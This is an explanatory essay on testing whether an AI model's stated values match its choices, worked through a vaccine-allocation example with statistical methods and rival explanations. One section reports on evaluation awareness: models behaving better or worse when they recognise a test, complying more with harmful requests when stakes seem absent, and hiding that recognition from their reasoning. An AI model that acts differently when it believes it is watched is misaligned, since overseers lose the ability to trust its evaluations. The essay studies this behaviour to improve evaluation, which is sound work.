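An evaluator can test for a commitment to equality by having the model allocate ten doses between two districts, one at a time in a single conversation, with a record of where the earlier doses went. A model with that commitment should give each district about five. But if the ministry's software will start a new conversation for every dose, the model's lean in isolated choices better predicts what the districts will get.

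Flanigan and Si also simulated people who were sometimes undecided between two candidates for a scarce good. Each candidate had five features, and a learning algorithm estimated how much weight each person gave them. In some simulations, undecided people had to choose anyway, so they tossed a coin, followed the feature that mattered most to them or picked the candidate most like themselves. The error in the learned weights was then 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the value at stake on average, but the worst ones lost 17 to 39 percent.

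Letting people report indecision usually made learning much faster. In one typical setting, the error after 100 questions, on a scale that runs to 2, was 0.014 when people could report indecision and 0.16 when they had to choose, even though undecided people behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed. The error was 0.34 when the algorithm discarded undecided answers, as Mahajan and colleagues did with neutral answers when they built their rankings.

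An undecided answer is useful because it shows that two options are close. If a model can't choose between treating 20 high-risk residents and treating 60 low-risk ones, it probably gives a high-risk resident about three times the weight. Flanigan and Si point to older formulas that include such answers, among them the version of Bradley–Terry that Roger Davidson published in 1970:

P(equal) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

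Here d is East's score minus West's, and ν measures how readily the model answers "equal". When it doesn't answer "equal", it picks East and West in the ratio e^d to 1. If ν is 2 and d is 0, the model answers "equal" half the time. If d rises to 2, it still answers "equal" 39 percent of the time, but it picks East 53 percent of the time and West 7 percent. A model can therefore give neutral answers often and still strongly favor one side in the rest.

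The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. A model trained to be reticent might answer "equal" regardless of its scores, so an evaluator still has to compare its neutral answers with its forced choices.

### Showing a lean and showing neutrality

Suppose the model chooses once in each of 400 matched pairs, without a lottery, and picks the richer district 228 times. That is 57 percent, with a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 52.1 to 61.9 percent. The interval excludes 50 percent, so the result contradicts indifference.

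This calculation assumes 400 independent choices. If the evaluator ran 20 scenarios 20 times each, choices within a scenario would probably be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, equivalent to about 138 independent choices. The interval would then run from about 49 to 65 percent, which includes an even split. For the same total number of choices, using more scenarios with fewer repeats of each would therefore give a more precise estimate.

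Showing that a model is neutral is harder than showing that it leans one way. If a model splits 40 pairs 20–20, the 95 percent interval still runs from about 35 to 65 percent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model changes its performance, points out that failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence, because a small enough test can't detect any difference.

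The usual way to test for neutrality is an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, such as five percentage points either side of 50 percent, and runs two one-sided tests. The answer counts as neutral within that margin only if one test rejects a true rate of 45 percent or less and the other rejects a true rate of 55 percent or more. With a 5 percent error rate for each test, this means checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies wholly between 45 and 55 percent.

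For a model whose true rate is exactly 50 percent, the number of pairs that gives an 80 percent chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The 1.282 allows a 10 percent chance of failing on each side, and 0.25 is the variance of a single even choice. With only 400 pairs, a perfectly neutral model would pass about 27 percent of the time. If the true rate were 51 percent, the evaluator would need about 1,000 pairs.

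The margin determines how uneven an allocation can be and still count as neutral, and it affects how many pairs the test needs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a five-point margin to test whether models behaved alike, then repeated the analysis with margins of three and seven. In the vaccine test, a three-point margin would require about 2,400 pairs and a seven-point margin about 440. *Relative Bias* (2025) sets its margin from the variation among a group of baseline models and compares the target model with their average. That method would miss a lean towards East that all the models shared. The ministry could choose a margin by considering the consequences of an uneven split. Over 1,000 single doses, a five-point margin would allow 550 for East and 450 for West, which may be too uneven for a vaccine but acceptable for free calendars.

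A result can also be statistically significant without being large. The model chose the richer district in 228 of 400 cases, which shows that it leans that way, but the confidence interval includes 53 percent, so the lean may not exceed five points.

Even a model that passes may not stay neutral once someone argues for one side. Blandfort and colleagues tried a stricter definition of neutrality, which required the 95 percent interval to lie between 45 and 55 percent, and found uneven responses to opposite cues in about the same share of neutral-looking cases as before. They also found uneven responses in 39 percent of neutral-looking cases on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A thorough evaluation should therefore rerun some pairs, once with a plea for East and once with the same plea for West.

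### How closely two noisy measures can agree

A different limit applies when researchers correlate stated and revealed rankings, or compare many models at once. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences and not from noise. Random noise lowers a correlation according to a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

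If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.5 and an allocation task has a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation between them can't exceed √0.4, or 0.63, even if both measure the same trait. An observed correlation of 0.5 would imply a true correlation of about 0.79. *The reliability paradox* applies this correction to tests of self-control in people. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* demonstrates the effect with real data by repeatedly discarding some of the answers to two tests and recalculating the correlation, which tended to be lower than in the full data.

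Repeating the questionnaire can raise the ceiling. If the errors are independent, averaging four runs raises the questionnaire's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the ceiling from 0.63 to 0.8. Averaging won't remove an error that every run shares, such as one caused by a misleading word in the question.

The ceiling affects how to interpret some earlier results. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the tendency to give in to other people's opinions changed completely between conversations, so it was too unstable for any self-report from a separate conversation to predict. Noise can't explain every low correlation, however, because it pulls correlations towards zero and can turn a positive one negative only by chance.

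### Rival explanations for a gap

When the allocations depart from the prediction, the evaluator has to rule out explanations other than a hidden priority:

| Explanation | How it could produce a gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers vary from run to run | Repeat identical prompts and compare the gap with the variation between repeats |
| Option order | The model favours whichever district comes first | Use both orders and estimate the position effect |
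| List shape | The model spends evenly across listed items, and East has more of them | Regroup the items without changing what they cover |
| Poor planning | The model runs out of time or tokens before it reaches West | Compare its plan with the best plans for each priority, then swap the names |
| Deference to the user | The model follows a hint about what the user wants | Remove the hint, then add equal hints for each district |
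| A legitimate contextual reason | The model expects East to store vaccine better | State that storage is the same in both districts |
| Recognition of the test | The model acts for an assessor, or assumes that nothing is at stake | Compare an obvious test with a plausible work task |

Several of these can operate together, so it helps to change one thing at a time on the same pairs. If stating the storage conditions reduces a lean from 57 to 52 percent, beliefs about storage probably account for about five of the seven points above 50. The model's explanation can suggest which fact to specify, but confirming that the fact matters requires rerunning the pairs with it specified.

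Evaluators who find the cause of the behaviour still have to judge whether it is acceptable. An official may have good reasons to put East first, and a model that follows that instruction is working as intended. Blandfort and colleagues similarly distinguish adapting to a user's relevant needs or credible evidence, which can be appropriate, from yielding to social pressure or biased examples.

### When a model recognises the test

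*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that reasoning models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. A model that recognises the vaccine story as a test might therefore take extra care to be fair, or might pick a district carelessly.

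Betley and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about values. They reran the donation bet, in which a model's estimate decides whether money goes to a good or a bad cause, but this time told the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. The bias fell in almost all the models they reran. It nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates began to lean the other way. An evaluation that is recognisable as a test could therefore miss a bias that appears in ordinary use.

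Betley and colleagues infer that the original bias probably didn't come from models silently detecting the test, because the note would have changed nothing if they had already detected it. This inference is plausible but not conclusive. If a model had picked up only weak signs of a test, the note could have made it more careful by confirming them. A note about testing behaviour may also work as an instruction to behave well.

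Anthropic suppressed certain patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then misbehaved more and was less likely to mention that it was being tested. This is what one would expect if recognising tests had been improving the model's behaviour, though suppressing those patterns might have changed other things too.

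Other results suggest that recognising a test often makes little difference to how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it varied independently. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models acknowledged hints about a user's preference more openly when the hints came from the user than from a tool. Removing every transcript in which a model treated the task as a test reduced that difference by no more than 0.002 in any model.

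Any evaluator can use this filter with little effort, but it catches only the recognition that a model writes down. For Claude Opus 4.8, Betley and colleagues found clear signs of recognition in 5.1 percent of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6 percent of the summaries, and most outside evaluators can see only the summaries. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has behaved as though it recognised a test without any trace of this in its reasoning.

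An evaluator with access to a model's internals can also try to make it behave during a test as it would in ordinary use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add optional labels called type hints to its Python code mainly when it was being tested. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it wrote code during tests as it did in ordinary use. They derived the adjustment from the model as it was before the extra training, so they didn't need to know which habit the training would add.

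A model's internal activity is a less reliable sign that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and ordinary use in all six open-weight models it examined. But when *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format of prompts separately from their purpose, the detectors responded overwhelmingly to the layout of standard benchmarks. Such a signal may therefore show only that a prompt is formatted like a benchmark.

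Task design may be the most practical way to control whether a model recognises a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on whether the task itself was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. A short stock sheet that needs completing may therefore work better than a detailed story about a dying city. The evaluator could present the same matched pairs as a stock sheet, as an openly labelled test and as a moral dilemma. They would need about 800 pairs in each version to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 57 percent lean in one from an even split in another.

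### What a confirmed gap means for evaluators

If the lean survives every control and the model had clearly said that the districts have equal claims, a questionnaire can't replace an allocation test for how the model divides vaccines between richer and poorer districts. The model could still be even-handed about kidneys or nationality. Developers can keep using questionnaires to find topics that need testing and to check what a model tells the public, but they should validate each questionnaire against the model's choices before using it to predict those choices.

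A model can describe a dispute fairly even if its allocations are biased, so a score for political even-handedness is still a valid measure of its conversation. A developer could publish an allocation result alongside that score, with the margin and the number of pairs.

An audit before deployment should use the product's own instructions, tools and output format, because each can change the model's choices. Auditors should also be free to reach no verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A ministry left without a verdict could first let the model allocate a small supply of vaccine, with officials approving each allocation, and compare the doses that go to similar rich and poor districts. These real allocations would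 also provide evidence that a test can't.

### Whether to trust the choice or the statement

Many researchers treat choices as a better guide to a model's values than its stated views, because training can directly shape the wording of an answer and because the choices determine how many doses each district receives. On this view, a model that says "equal" but repeatedly favours East values East more.

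Statements can also be useful evidence because they can express a general principle, while choices depend on the order of the options, the shape of the list and the model's skill at planning. In Flanigan and Si's example, an allocator could state its commitment to equality even though none of its isolated choices would reveal it.

Research on people gives this side some support. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that, in French schools serving low-income families, questionnaires predicted relevant outcomes better than a behavioural task. This may be because a questionnaire covers typical behaviour over a long period, while a task captures a single moment. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* cites a large study in which behavioural measures of impulsivity gave less consistent results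 on retesting than self-reports.

These findings may not carry over to models. A student answering a questionnaire can remember years of their own behaviour, but a model may have no record of its past allocations. The pattern of reliability can also be reversed, as in the value dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues studied, where the choices of both models gave more stable rankings than their stated views did.

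A third position is that neither measure reflects a stable value. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model's self-reports and behaviour are linked only in particular contexts and don't reflect durable traits. Mahajan and colleagues found that many models have no clean ordering of values when neutral answers are available. Blandfort and colleagues describe their own audit as a probe of choices under pressure, not a direct measurement of values.

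This position is convincing for behaviour that changes completely from one conversation to the next, but less so for preferences that recur. The models that Slama and colleagues tested ranked charities in one conversation and gave donors closely matching advice in another, though the questions were similar. An evaluator can test which case applies by measuring the lean towards East in half of the scenarios and using it to predict the lean in the other half, which should use different goods and formats. If the prediction succeeds, the model has a stable tendency, whether or not "value" is the right word for it. If it fails, the evaluator can describe what the model did in each setting but has no general priority to report.

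For the ministry, the best single predictor of how the model will allocate doses is a choice it makes under conditions close to the real ones. Officials still need the model's stated view to know what it will say when a resident of West asks why the dose went to East.
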